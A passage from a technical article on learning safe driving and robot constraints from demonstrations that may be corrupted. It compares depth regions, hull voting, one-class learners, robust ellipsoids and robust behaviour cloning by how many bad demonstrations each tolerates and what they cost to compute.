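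If k is too large, D_k is empty. Rousseeuw and Hubert note that some point always has depth at least n/(d + 1), rounded up. Such points are called *centerpoints*, and their existence follows from Helly's theorem about overlapping convex sets. For 200 demonstrations with 19 features, n/(d + 1) is 10, so D_10 is never empty and the rule can always tolerate nine bad demonstrations. The guaranteed region may be tiny, as in the example with four drivers, where it contained only the point (2, 2).

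Abbas and colleagues show that nobody can improve on this limit in general. In 19 dimensions, 20 points can form the corners of a simplex, the counterpart of a triangle. If ten of the 200 demonstrations are at each corner, D_10 is the whole simplex, but D_11 is empty. If ten demonstrations may be bad, they could be the ten at any one corner, and no point stays in the hull of the remaining 190 whichever corner is removed.

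With real data, the method can usually tolerate a larger share of bad demonstrations than the worst-case limit. For samples from a log-concave distribution (a broad class that includes the normal distribution), Nagy and Dvořák give a largest depth share of at least 1/e, or about 37%, whatever the number of features. A developer can also check whether D_k is empty before using it. The worst-case limit is higher when there are fewer features. With four features, the method can always tolerate 39 bad demonstrations out of 200. But dropping a feature that some cost depends on would invalidate the safety proof.

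An attacker may also want to make the learner useless. Adding demonstrations can't do this if k is a fixed count, because an extra demonstration never lowers the depth of any other point. It can if k is a fixed share of the demonstrations, because the required count then grows with the total. An insider who deletes or overwrites m good demonstrations lowers any point's depth by at most m, so the learned set still contains every point that had a depth of at least k + m in the clean data.

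When D_k is empty, the developer can use the deepest point alone, known as Tukey's median. Donoho and Gasko (1992), in *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness*, proved that its breakdown point is at least 1/(d + 1). Various estimators that reject apparent outliers and average the rest have breakdown points of at most 1/(d + 1). A single policy is a poor safe set, but it could serve as a default while the developer collects more demonstrations.

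### The cost of computing it

Nagy and Dvořák measured how long it took to compute a single depth region for random samples from a normal distribution. The table gives the times in seconds.

| Data points | 2 features | 3 features | 4 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 296 |
| 500 | 0.31 | 10 | 72,011 |

The last figure is 20 hours, for a problem with only four features. Finding the depth of points chosen in advance is much faster. With the same 500 data points in four dimensions, it took half a second for 1,000 chosen points. A planner could therefore propose policies and test the depth of each without computing the region's faces.

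Testing a point's depth also becomes hard as the number of features grows. Rousseeuw and Hubert report that exact algorithms take on the order of n^(d−1) log n steps for n demonstrations with d features. For 200 demonstrations and ten features, n^(d−1) is 200⁹, or about 5 × 10²⁰. Abbas and colleagues note that checking whether a point is a centerpoint is co-NP-complete, so there is probably no method that stays fast for every number of features.

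Approximating depth is faster than computing it exactly, but can overestimate it. In *Tukey's Depth for Object Data*, Dai and Lopez-Pintado (2021) examine a finite number of cuts, in time that grows as n³ and doesn't depend on the dimension. They designed the method for exploring data such as brain scans and evolutionary trees, where a small error does little harm. Because depth is a minimum over all cuts, leaving some out can overestimate it but never underestimate it. A learner that used such an approximation would sometimes accept policies with too little support, and optimising for reward would tend to select them.

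Algorithms that construct centerpoints err in the safer direction, because they return a point whose depth reaches a stated level with high probability. Depth regions are convex, so the convex hull of several such points also lies inside the region. However, the fast algorithms reach a lower depth than the best possible. Dutta and Pisula list a 2019 method by Har-Peled and Jones with a depth share of roughly 1/(2(d + 2)²), which is 1/882 for 19 features. Tolerating nine bad demonstrations would then take about 8,000 demonstrations, compared with 181 for exact centerpoints.

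Dutta and Pisula's own algorithm guarantees a share proportional to 1/(d log d log log d), close to the ideal 1/(d + 1), and its running time grows roughly as d^5.5. They don't specify the constant of proportionality, so their theorem can't be used to calculate how many demonstrations a given problem needs. They also describe a 2024 algorithm with a better rate, but it is impractical because it needs at least 2⁸⁰ steps.

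### Voting between groups

Another rule takes less computation and does not use depth. To tolerate m bad demonstrations, the learner divides the data into more than m groups that share no demonstrations, takes the convex hull of each group, and accepts a policy only if it lies in at least m + 1 of the hulls.

A counting argument shows that accepted policies are safe. Each bad demonstration is in only one group, so m of them can spoil at most m hulls. At least one of the m + 1 hulls that contain an accepted policy is therefore built entirely from good demonstrations, and the policy is a mixture of those. Abbas and colleagues describe the same argument for a division into exactly m + 1 groups whose hulls all overlap, called a Tverberg partition. Earlier work on robot networks used such partitions to find safe meeting points.

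Everything that voting accepts also has depth at least m + 1. For any cut through an accepted policy, each hull that contains the policy must have a demonstration on each side, since otherwise the whole hull would lie on the other side. The groups share no demonstrations, so each side has at least m + 1 demonstrations. *Interplay Between Resilience and Accuracy in Resilient Vector Consensus in Multi-Agent Networks* (2020) states a special case, in which the number of groups is the largest that always works. Since the accepted set lies inside D_{m+1}, the bound by the (m + 1)-th highest cost applies to voting too.

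Voting takes little compute because it doesn't require computing the faces of a hull. A policy lies in a group's hull if it is a weighted average of the group's demonstrations, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. A linear program can find such weights or show that none exist, so testing a policy against 20 groups of 100 demonstrations takes 20 small linear programs. If there are exactly m + 1 groups, the planner can include all the weights in its own optimisation and search for the best policy that every group supports.

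With more than m + 1 groups, the accepted set may not be convex, because different policies can get their votes from different groups. Mixing two accepted policies is still safe, since D_{m+1} is convex and contains both. Extra groups also help keep the learner useful. An insider could shrink a group's hull to a point by overwriting the group with copies of one overcautious driver. With 2m + 1 groups, m ruined groups can't block a policy that lies in the hulls of all the others.

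Voting is cautious because of how the demonstrations are split into groups. Take the example with three good drivers at each corner of the triangle and two bad ones at (9, 9), and suppose each of three groups has one good driver from each corner. Even if the bad drivers are in different groups, one group's hull is the true triangle and the other two contain it, so requiring all three votes gives the right answer. But if each group has the three good drivers from a different corner, and both bad drivers join the group from (0, 0), that group's hull is the segment from (0, 0) to (9, 9) and the other two hulls are single points. No policy then gets more than one vote, although D_3 is still the whole triangle.

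A random split avoids such bad luck only if there is plenty of data. Dutta and Pisula prove that s random groups share at least one point, with high probability, if the number of demonstrations is at least

(16/3) · s² · d · log(3s).

For ten groups, this is about 3,600 demonstrations with two features and about 34,500 with 19. Fewer may be enough in practice, but each group needs at least d + 1 demonstrations for its hull to have any volume. If 200 demonstrations with 19 features are split into ten groups, each group has the minimum of 20, and ten such thin hulls are unlikely to have a policy in common. With a carefully chosen split, 181 demonstrations could be enough, but Abbas and colleagues note that finding the best split is NP-hard, so it is probably impractical for large problems. The fastest approximation they describe requires at least 2^d demonstrations per group, which is more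 than 500,000 for 19 features.

### Voting with other learners

The counting argument works for any constraint learner, not just convex hulls, as long as the learner learns a safe set whenever all the demonstrations in its group are good. Voting can therefore protect learners for which nobody has defined anything like depth, including neural networks. But the neural methods tested on simulated robots often failed to meet this condition even with clean data, and voting can't correct a mistake that every group's learner makes.

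Partition-based certified defences use the same idea to protect a policy's choice of action. *COPA* (2022) applies it to offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on stored trajectories without new trials. The method assigns each trajectory to one of u parts, trains a separate subpolicy on each part, and combines the subpolicies. Each assignment depends only on the trajectory being assigned, so an added trajectory doesn't move the others and can change only one subpolicy.

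With a plain majority vote, this gives a *certificate*, a number of corrupted trajectories that provably can't change a decision. Suppose that in some situation 35 out of 50 subpolicies brake and 15 accelerate. Adding a trajectory can switch at most one vote, so an attacker needs ten to force a tie, and the certificate is nine. Overwriting a trajectory can switch two votes, because the original disappears from one part and the replacement may land in another. This lowers the certificate to four.

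Hull voting avoids this loss. When a good demonstration is removed from a group, the remaining demonstrations are still good and their hull is still safe, so only the group that receives the replacement can become unsafe. A rule with m = 9 is therefore safe whether nine demonstrations are overwritten or nine are added.

A certificate of this kind guarantees only that the attack didn't change the action, which may have been unsafe from the start. If 35 subpolicies learned to drive too close from the uncorrupted data, the certificate guarantees only that the attack didn't change that behavior. The guarantee for hull voting covers safety itself, but it depends on good demonstrations and linear costs. Both methods leave each learner with less data, since each of 50 learners sees only 2% of the trajectories.

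### When one contributor supplies many demonstrations

All these guarantees depend on the number of bad demonstrations, but a mistake or attack often affects every demonstration from one source. Suppose a taxi company supplies 30 of 200 demonstrations and its speed sensors read 20% too low. All 30 may then be bad, and neither D_10 nor a vote that tolerates nine bad demonstrations offers any protection. Averaging each driver's trajectories, as CoCoRL does, doesn't solve this, because the company's drivers are separate demonstrators whose sensors have the same fault.

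The solution is to count sources, which for voting means putting all of a contributor's demonstrations in the same group. A bad contributor then spoils only one hull, however many demonstrations he supplied, and the rule can tolerate m bad contributors. *COPA* assigns trajectories by their content, which scatters a contributor's trajectories over many parts. A contributor with 30 bad trajectories could therefore corrupt as many as 30 of the 50 subpolicies.

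Depth can also count contributors instead of demonstrations. The source depth of a point is the smallest number of different contributors with a demonstration on one side of any cut through that point. If fewer than k contributors are bad, the three-step proof still works with contributors in place of demonstrations. The region of points with source depth at least k is also still convex.

Counting sources can permit more behaviour at the same level of protection. Suppose 40 contributors supply five demonstrations each, and the developer wants to tolerate three bad contributors. Ordinary depth must allow for 15 bad demonstrations, so it requires k = 16. Source depth requires only four contributors. Any side of a cut with 16 demonstrations includes at least four contributors, so source depth accepts every policy that ordinary depth accepts. It can also accept a rare manoeuvre that four contributors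 each demonstrate once, which ordinary depth at k = 16 cannot.

The developer still has to decide what counts as a source. An attacker who opens ten accounts looks like ten contributors, so an open collection needs some check on identity. Unintentional faults can also affect more than one company, since two drivers from different companies may use the same sensor model, and one annotator may have approved both their recordings. For the guarantee to cover a fault in any company, sensor model or annotator, demonstrations that share any of these must go in the same group. If one person checked all the recordings, every recording goes in the same group, and a vote between groups can't protect against that person's mistakes.

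## Boundaries that leave some demonstrations outside

Depth rules take too much computing once there are more than a few features. One-class learners need less. They draw one boundary around most of the demonstrations and let a few fall outside it. They need examples only of normal behaviour, so they suit a developer who has only recordings of approved driving. They also tolerate isolated errors that would stretch a convex hull. How well they resist a deliberate attack depends on which demonstrations end up outside the boundary.

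### The one-class support vector machine

Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (2000), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, start from a kernel k(x, x′), a measure of how similar two examples are. The Gaussian kernel equals 1 for identical examples and is close to 0 for very different ones. A kernel amounts to placing each example x at a point Φ(x) in a space with many dimensions. The learner looks for a flat boundary there, w · Φ(x) = ρ, that separates most of the n examples from the origin. It minimises

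½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σ_i ξ_i, subject to w · Φ(x_i) ≥ ρ − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0,

where ξ_i is the amount by which example i falls short of the boundary. In the original features the boundary can curve, and it can enclose several separate groups.

The solution gives each example a weight α_i and accepts a new x if Σ_i α_i k(x_i, x) ≥ ρ. The weights add up to 1, and none can exceed 1/(νn). Every example outside the boundary has the maximum weight, so at most νn examples can be outside. With 200 demonstrations and ν = 5%, the limit is ten. For smooth distributions, Schölkopf and colleagues prove that the share outside approaches ν as the sample grows.

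The cap on weights also limits how much the severity of an error matters. Moving an outside example slightly farther from the boundary, at right angles to it, does not move the boundary. With a Gaussian kernel, a false speed of 60 metres per second is already unlike every other example, so a false speed of 600 does no more harm.

### Excluding a share without excluding the bad share

The parameter ν limits how many demonstrations fall outside the boundary but does not determine which ones. Suppose 190 of 200 demonstrations show ten common manoeuvres, each performed by 19 drivers. Of the other ten, four show good drivers each performing a different rare manoeuvre, and six are identical recordings of a dangerous manoeuvre, added by an attacker. Suppose also that the kernel treats different manoeuvres as completely dissimilar.

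The optimal solution then spreads the total weight as evenly as possible over the 15 manoeuvres. A manoeuvre falls outside only if its demonstrations reach their maximum weight before they reach an equal share. At ν = 10%, the maximum is 0.05 per demonstration. The four rare manoeuvres get only 0.05 each, and the other eleven get 0.073 each, which six planted recordings can easily supply.

| ν | Four rare, genuine manoeuvres | Planted manoeuvre |
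|---|---|---|
| Below 7.5% | Accepted | Accepted |
| Between 7.5% and 35% | Rejected | Accepted |
| Above 35% | Rejected | Rejected |

Although 3% of the demonstrations are bad, setting ν to 3% excludes nothing. Over a wide range of higher values, the learner excludes only good drivers. An attacker benefits from making the bad demonstrations alike. Honest errors are often scattered, which makes them more likely to fall outside the boundary.

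Schölkopf and colleagues show a similar effect in a small two-dimensional example. At ν = 0.5, a few stray points in one corner had almost no influence on the boundary, but at ν = 0.1 they did affect it. With a narrower kernel, they affected the boundary even at ν = 0.5.

The method also depends on which features it is given. In their test on handwritten digits, it picked out hard-to-read and mislabeled digits only because the researchers had added each digit's label to its features. A clearly written 3 labeled "8" is a normal image, and it looks wrong only when compared with its label. Similarly, a tailgating run recorded as safe looks unusual only if the features include the gap to the car ahead.

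### Exact breakdown points for two-class learners

Zhao, Yu and Liu note that research on breakdown points in classification is limited. *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine* (Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda, 2014) gives one exact result, for ordinary two-class support vector machines. These learn from examples of both labels, so a constraint learner can use the result only if it also has recorded violations.

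A single extreme example can move the boundary of a standard support vector machine a long way, because the penalty for misclassifying it has no upper limit. The robust version drops a share μ of the examples, those with the worst penalties, and fits the boundary to the rest. Let r be the share of the rarer label in the clean data. (Here ν controls how many examples help to set the boundary.) If

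μ < r/2 and ν − μ ≤ 2(r − 2μ),

then the breakdown point is exactly μ for bounded kernels such as the Gaussian. With an unbounded kernel, such as the plain linear one, the full guarantee also needs ν − μ > 2μ. Kanamori and colleagues define the breakdown point as the largest share that the classifier withstands, which is one example less than the smallest share that breaks it.

The limit r/2 is strict when violations are rare. With 950 safe runs and 50 unsafe ones, r is 5% and μ must stay below 2.5%. If an attacker relabels 25 of the unsafe runs as safe, a learner that drops 25 runs might drop the other 25 unsafe ones, leaving no runs labeled unsafe. The developer also sees only the contaminated labels. If 5% of the recorded labels are "unsafe", the true share could be as low as 3.3%, which lowers the guaranteed tolerance to about 1.7%.

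Below the breakdown point, the classifier stays bounded but may not be accurate. Kanamori and colleagues relabeled members of the rarer class in several standard datasets and measured errors on clean test data. On a spam dataset with linear kernels, the robust and standard versions both had an error rate of 8.3% without contamination. With 15% of the training labels wrong, the error rate rose to 20.1% for the robust version and 25.6% for the standard one. In theory, the robust version can withstand almost 20% wrong labels on these data, so its error more than doubled within that limit. On a breast cancer dataset with Gaussian kernels and 15% wrong labels, the robust version did slightly worse than the standard one, with error rates of 16.0% and 15.0%. The theorem also describes the best possible solution, but the practical algorithm may stop at a worse one.

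None of this applies to the one-class machine. With a Gaussian kernel, its w is an average of vectors of length 1, so w can't grow without limit, and by the usual definition the method never breaks down. But that guarantee is weak, as the example with six planted recordings shows.

### Dragging the centre of a ball

The simplest one-class boundary is a ball of fixed radius around the average of the data. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a version that updates the average whenever a new point falls inside the ball. Intrusion detection systems use this method to model normal network traffic. Because the ball moves with the average, the points it accepts can shift the boundary. A car company that keeps retraining on recordings from its customers would face a similar risk.

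Suppose the average top speed is 34 metres per second, the radius is 6, and each new driver's speed moves the average 1/100 of the way toward it. The learner then accepts speeds up to 40. An attacker who submits 40 raises the average by 0.06 and the limit to 40.06. If the attacker keeps submitting the highest accepted speed, the limit reaches 46 after 100 submissions and passes 60 after 334. The learner accepts every submission because each is within 6 of the current average.

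If the attacker supplies all the new data, i submissions move the centre by i/n radii, where n is the length of the memory. The centre is much harder to move if the learner never forgets old points, because each new point counts for less than the one before. The displacement is then at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, so reaching 60 would take about 2,700 submissions instead of 334. But such a learner also adapts very slowly to genuine changes in driving.

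Honest data change the result more than a long memory does. Suppose the attacker supplies a share ν of the new points. With probability ν, the next point pushes the centre outwards by 1/n of a radius. With probability 1 − ν, it comes from an honest driver and on average pulls the centre back by 1/n of its current displacement. The two effects balance at a displacement of

ν/(1 − ν)

radii, and the expected displacement never exceeds this, however long the attack lasts. At ν = 5% it is 0.053 radii, which would raise the speed limit from 40 to only about 40.3. At 20% it is a quarter of a radius, and at 50% a whole one. (The formula matches the bound for malicious errors, but here it measures a distance instead of an error rate.)

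The bound assumes that the ball starts in the right place and that the learner keeps accepting honest points. Once the centre has moved, though, some slow drivers fall outside the ball and no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore also analyse a learner that returns to a safe state when it rejects more than a share α of honest points. The bound becomes

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)),

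or 0.058 radii for ν = 5% and α = 0.5%. Measuring α requires a sample of data that the developer trusts.

Experiments on recorded web traffic agreed well with the theory. Kloft and Laskov took 20 types of attack, which lay 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the ball, and calculated that an attacker would need to control 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic to get them accepted. For one type with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, a simulated attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. An attacker who controlled all the new data could get any of the types accepted by overwriting at most 35% of the original training points.

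Protection therefore depends on how far the dangerous behaviour is from the boundary. Half the data would have to be corrupted for the ball to include a manoeuvre one radius outside it, but very little for one just outside. The ball may also contain unsafe behaviour before any data is corrupted. For three safe drivers at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), the smallest ball around their average that includes all of them also includes (3.4, 3.4), which has a cost of 6.8 against a limit of 4.

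### Trees that learn boxes

Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, apply a one-class learner directly to constraints. Their data points are the features of individual steps, such as speed and distances to other cars. The tree algorithm comes from Itani, Lecron and Fortemps (2018), in *A One-Class Classification Decision Tree Based on Kernel Density Estimation*. For each feature, the algorithm:

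1. estimates how densely the data cover each value, by replacing every data point with a small bell curve and adding the curves up;
2. keeps the intervals where the density is at least 5% of its peak, and splits them at deep dips;
3. drops any interval that holds less than 2% of the training data;
4. shrinks the remaining intervals to fit the points inside them.

It then splits the data on the feature whose intervals fit most tightly and repeats the process within each interval. (Itani and colleagues used these percentages.) The result is a set of boxes, and everything outside them is forbidden. Baert and colleagues turn the boxes into readable rules and discard the rules that a learning agent rarely breaks.

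Their method learned from the HighD motorway recordings to forbid speeds below 20.67 or above 47.47 metres per second and gaps under 18.83 metres. A car trained with the learned rules left the road less often, collided less often and earned more reward than one trained without constraints or with hand-designed penalties. The researchers could not count violations, because nobody knows the true constraints. One learned rule pushed the car towards the left lanes, which they acknowledge may not be desirable.

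Baert and colleagues claim that the tree is naturally robust to a small number of bad examples, but none of their experiments varies that number. The density estimate provides some protection because isolated bad steps fall in sparse regions, which the algorithm cuts off. But steps from one trajectory tend to be alike. If 50 drivers supply equally long recordings and one of them tailgates at a steady distance throughout, his steps make up 2% of the data, enough for the algorithm to keep his interval.

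For some features, a single false step is enough to move the boundary. Baert and colleagues add rules that forbid any value outside the range seen in the demonstrations. They take this range from all the demonstrations, including those the density estimate would cut off. These rules can only forbid more, so a false extreme does no harm if the tree already limits that feature. But if the tree never splits on a feature, the observed extremes are its only limits. This appears to be true of speed in the motorway rules, because the speed limits lack the extra conditions that limits from deeper splits would have. If so, one false reading of 60 would raise the limit from 47.47 to 60.

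Itani and colleagues tested the tree with contaminated training data. They added random outliers to each of six standard datasets, equal to 2%, 5%, 10% or 15% of the dataset's size, and compared the tree with other methods, including the one-class support vector machine. The table shows the percentage of accepted test cases that were genuine when outliers were added at the 15% level. A method that accepted everything would score about 87%.

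| Dataset | One-class tree | One-class support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Australian | 100 | 88 |
| Diabetes | 99 | 97 |
| Ionosphere | 98 | 82 |
| Iris | 86 | 89 |
| Satimage | 98 | 97 |
| Segment | 87 | 93 |

On four datasets the tree rejected nearly all the outliers, but on Iris and Segment it rejected almost none. Random outliers are also easier to reject because they are spread thinly. When Itani and colleagues instead used members of one class as outliers for another, both methods scored between 85 and 88 on the diabetes data, about what accepting everything would score. Bad driving demonstrations probably resemble this harder case, since a tailgater drives normally in most other respects.

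The paper by Baert and colleagues also wrongly states that the union of boxes is convex because unions preserve convexity, which they do not in general. In its example, an agent has to go around an obstacle, and the tree learns two boxes that form an L. The points (0.1, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.9) are both in the L, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.6), is inside the obstacle. The L shape is useful for judging individual steps, because any convex region containing both points would include part of the obstacle. However, CoCoRL's proof that mixtures of safe policies are safe does not apply to the tree.

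### Robust ellipsoids

If the good data form a single roughly elliptical cloud, a learner can fit an ellipsoid to it. The ordinary covariance (a measure of the cloud's spread in every direction) breaks down with one bad point, as the mean does. The minimum covariance determinant method finds the h points out of n that form the tightest cloud and uses their mean and covariance. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) gives its breakdown point as about (n − h)/n, up to a maximum of one half. With h = 0.75n, the method withstands almost 25% bad data. On clean normal data with ten features, a refined version is 94% as efficient as the ordinary estimate for the centre and 88% for the spread. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (2017) also counts the estimate as broken if the ellipsoid collapses to zero width in some direction, which for a constraint learner would mean forbidding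 nearly everything.

Dropping whole records works badly when errors affect single features. If each of 19 sensors is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, about 62% of records contain at least one error, and no choice of h works. *The Cellwise Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimator* (2022) addresses this by measuring contamination per feature instead of per record.

### What the developer has to know first

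All these methods have settings or guarantees that depend on how much of the data is bad.

| Method | Where the bad share comes in | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine | ν, which may have to be far above the bad share if the bad demonstrations are alike | A suitable kernel width |
| Robust two-class support vector machine | μ, at least the bad share | Labeled violations, and the true share of the rarer label |
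| Ball with a fixed radius | The attacker's share of new data, which limits how far the centre can move | A clean start, and a trusted sample to measure false alarms |
| One-class tree | The smallest interval to keep, as a share of the data | Features in which bad steps look unusual |
| Minimum covariance determinant | h, at most the number of good demonstrations | Good data in one elliptical cloud |

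Setting k in a depth rule requires the same information. Tuning these settings on held-out demonstrations doesn't solve the problem, because the held-out set contains the same contamination, and a boundary scores better on it by accepting the contaminated demonstrations.

An audit can put an upper limit on the share of bad demonstrations. If experts check 100 demonstrations drawn at random and find no violations, the developer can be 95% confident that less than about 3% of the whole set is bad. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 checks with no violations. The limit holds only if the experts can recognise violations and nobody adds demonstrations after the audit.

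## Policies copied from corrupted demonstrations

A robot can also learn to behave safely without inferring any constraint, by copying demonstrators who behaved safely. The usual method is *behaviour cloning*, which fits a policy π to N recorded state–action pairs so that it predicts the demonstrator's action in each situation. As Liu, Tang and colleagues write it, cloning picks the policy with the lowest average loss,

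(1/N) Σ_i −log π(a_i | s_i).

The loss on a state-action pair is small when the policy gives the recorded action a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Behavior cloning doesn't learn a safe set that anyone could inspect, so the policy learns the demonstrators' errors directly.

### An average copies the errors too

Suppose 100 recordings show a car catching up with a cyclist. The driver slows down in 99 of them and accelerates in one. The policy with the lowest average loss then accelerates 1% of the time. If a policy has a 1% chance of a dangerous action at each of 100 steps, it has a 63% chance of taking at least one. Using the convex hull of the demonstrations could be worse, because an optimiser can give the bad demonstration all the weight.

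For actions on a continuous scale, such as steering, developers often minimise squared error instead, so the policy learns the average of the demonstrated actions. A single extreme value can shift an average by any amount (a breakdown point of 1/N), although the limited range of real controls reduces the damage. If steering runs from −1 to 1, one false recording in 100 shifts the average by at most 0.02. But a flexible network mostly averages over similar situations. If a situation occurs only three times in the data, one false recording can shift the steering there by as much as 0.67, no matter how large the rest of the dataset is.

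### Robust Behavior Cloning

Liu, Tang and colleagues replace the average with a *median of means*, which averages within small batches and takes the median of the results. Take nine top speeds, one of them a false 1,000, in three random batches:

- 31, 36 and 35, with a mean of 34;
- 33, 38 and 1,000, with a mean of 357;
- 34, 32 and 37, with a mean of 34.3.

The median of the three means is 34.3, whereas the average of all nine speeds is 141.8. An attacker has to spoil half the batches to ruin the estimate. With batches of size b, the attacker must corrupt at least 1/(2b) of the data, or one value in six for batches of three.

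Robust Behavior Cloning applies the same idea to losses:

1. Split the N pairs at random into batches of size b, where b is at most 1/(3ε).
2. For a policy π and a challenger π′, compute the difference between their average losses on each batch j, ℓ_j(π) − ℓ_j(π′).
3. Take the median of these differences over all the batches.
4. Choose the policy whose strongest challenger beats it by the least:

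π̂ = argmin_π max_π′ median_j [ℓ_j(π) − ℓ_j(π′)].

Both policies are evaluated on the same batch, so a batch full of difficult steps doesn't disadvantage either one. The comparison policies include the expert's own, which should outperform any policy that differs much from it.

The limit on b keeps most batches clean. Each bad pair can spoil at most one batch, so the share of spoiled batches is at most εb, which is no more than a third. At ε = 10%, the limit 1/(3ε) is 3.33, so each batch holds three pairs. With 60,000 pairs there are 20,000 batches, and the 6,000 bad pairs can spoil at most 30% of them. In a random split some bad pairs share a batch, so about 73% (0.9³) of the batches are clean.

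Finding the exact solution is hard, so the practical algorithm approximates it. At every iteration it reshuffles the batches and finds the one with the median difference. It then changes π to lower the difference on that batch, and π′ to raise it.

Contests of this kind come from statistics. In *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*, Lecué and Lerasle (2017) proposed a "breakdown number" for such methods, which counts the outliers a dataset can contain before an estimator's guarantees deteriorate. Rodriguez and Valdora (2019) calculated the ordinary breakdown point in *The breakdown point of the median of means tournament*. In *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, de Juan and Mazuelas proved upper and lower bounds for several classes of distributions. Before that, how close the median of means comes to the best possible error against an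 adversary was known only for normally distributed data. Their bounds apply to estimating an average, which is simpler than choosing a policy.

### The error bound, and what the median overlooks

The main theorem of Liu, Tang and colleagues states that, with high probability,

E_s ‖π̂(·|s) − π_E(·|s)‖² = O( log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ ).

The left side is the squared total variation distance between the learned policy and the expert's policy π_E, averaged over the situations the expert meets. On the right, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, δ sets the chance that the bound fails, and τ is the final value of the contest. The theorem assumes there are finitely many candidates, including the expert's policy. The bound's first term is the same as for plain cloning on clean data, so the theorem seems to offer robustness without adding statistical error. Liu, Tang and colleagues suggest using a small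 τ as a certificate that the policy is accurate.

The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose the data are uncorrupted, the expert always slows down in fog, and foggy steps make up 10% of the data. The only other candidate policy differs from the expert only in never slowing down in fog. With batches of three, 73% of the batches contain no foggy step, and on those the two policies have exactly the same loss. The median difference in loss is therefore zero, and both candidates reach τ = 0. The bound then implies that the error shrinks to zero as N grows, but the second policy is wrong in 10% of situations however large N is. The proof wrongly moves a factor of N/b out of the expectation of an exponential, which in effect gives one batch of three pairs the weight of the whole dataset.

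The median ignores foggy steps, just as it ignores bad ones, because most batches contain none. With batches of size b, it can ignore any kind of situation that makes up less than 1 − 0.5^(1/b) of the data. The table gives this limit for the largest batch the method allows.

| Bad share ε | Largest batch | Clean batches in a random split | Share of situations the median can ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
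| 1% | 33 | 72% | 2% |
| 5% | 6 | 74% | 11% |
| 10% | 3 | 73% | 21% |
| 15% | 2 | 72% | 29% |
| 20% | 1 | 80% | 50% |

Above ε = 1/3, even a batch of one pair is too large, although the paper's definition of corrupted demonstrations allows any ε below one half. The objective doesn't require slowing down in fog, but the practical algorithm may still learn to do it, because it starts from random policies and the batch it picks will sometimes include foggy steps.

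Even a correct bound would cover only the average error, and a rare dangerous situation adds almost nothing to that average. Small errors can also lead a policy into situations that the expert never met, which the average does not measure. A recent survey, *Physical AI* (2026), warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success when the policy acts, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations it encounters.

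Liu, Tang and colleagues allow for this drift in a second theorem, which bounds the reward the policy loses by the square root of the first bound, divided by (1 − γ)². The same argument works if a cost replaces the reward, so it also limits how much more dangerous the copy can be than the expert. The limit is loose, though. With γ = 0.99, dividing by (1 − γ)² multiplies the square root by 10,000, while the total cost can't exceed 100. Ignoring constant factors, the theorem is informative only if the square root is below 0.01.

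Later theory is more favorable to cloning from clean data. Sriraman and colleagues report that, with the logarithmic loss, the number of recordings needed doesn't depend on the length of the task, as long as the total reward doesn't grow with length. They also report that the number can grow exponentially when the expert is noisy. This is compatible with the bounds of Liu, Tang and colleagues because the two papers study different errors. A noisy expert's mistakes happen during the run and change where it goes next, whereas the adversary in Robust Behavior Cloning alters the data after an expert has finished a clean run.

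### The 2022 experiments

Liu, Tang and colleagues tested their method on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a half-cheetah and a four-legged ant. They took 60,000 state–action pairs from trained agents and replaced the actions in up to 20% of them. The false actions were either the extreme values −1 and 1 or random values in between. They measured each learned policy's reward over 20 trials.

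Plain cloning failed badly as the share of false actions grew, but Robust Behavior Cloning, even with 20% false actions, did nearly as well as plain cloning from clean data. At 15% corruption, plain cloning stayed below the expert's level whether it had 5,000 state-action pairs or 80,000. This is probably because it was trained with squared error, which teaches a policy to output the average action. If 20% of the actions are −1 or 1 at random, that average is only 0.8 times the expert's action, so the robot pushes about 20% too weakly at every joint. More data makes the estimate of the average more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the expert's action.

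Liu, Tang and colleagues also compared their median method with the reweighted cloning of Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), from *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, and the median method earned more reward. Reweighted cloning trains in rounds and multiplies the loss on each state-action pair by the probability that the previous round's policy gave to the recorded action. Liu, Tang and colleagues warn that this can both discard genuine examples and amplify bad ones. Suppose drivers cross a solid line in 10% of the recordings of some situation. Plain cloning gives crossing a probability of 10%. One round of reweighting lowers that to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.81), or 1.2%, a second lowers it to 0.14%, and further rounds push it towards zero, whether the crossings were planted or genuine. If planted crossings made up 60% of the recordings of a rare situation, reweighting would raise the probability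 of crossing from 60% to 69%, then to 77%, and eventually towards 100%.

Robust Behavior Cloning took 2.4 to 4.2 times as much computing time to reach 95% of the expert's reward as plain cloning did on clean data.

These results are good evidence about scattered, random errors but weaker evidence about sabotage, because the false actions were random rather than aimed at the situations where they would do the most harm. At 20% corruption, the theorem also allows only batches of one pair, so it does little to explain why the method worked there. The researchers measured reward, not violations of any safety limit.

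### When whole runs are bad

In the 2022 tests, false actions were mixed in with correct ones in the same situations, so the correct ones were in the majority. When whole runs are bad, some situations may have no correct actions at all. If 10% of drivers take a short cut along the pavement, every recording made there is bad, and comparing the recorded actions can't reveal a better one. A car trained on all the recordings will probably keep driving along the pavement if it strays onto it.

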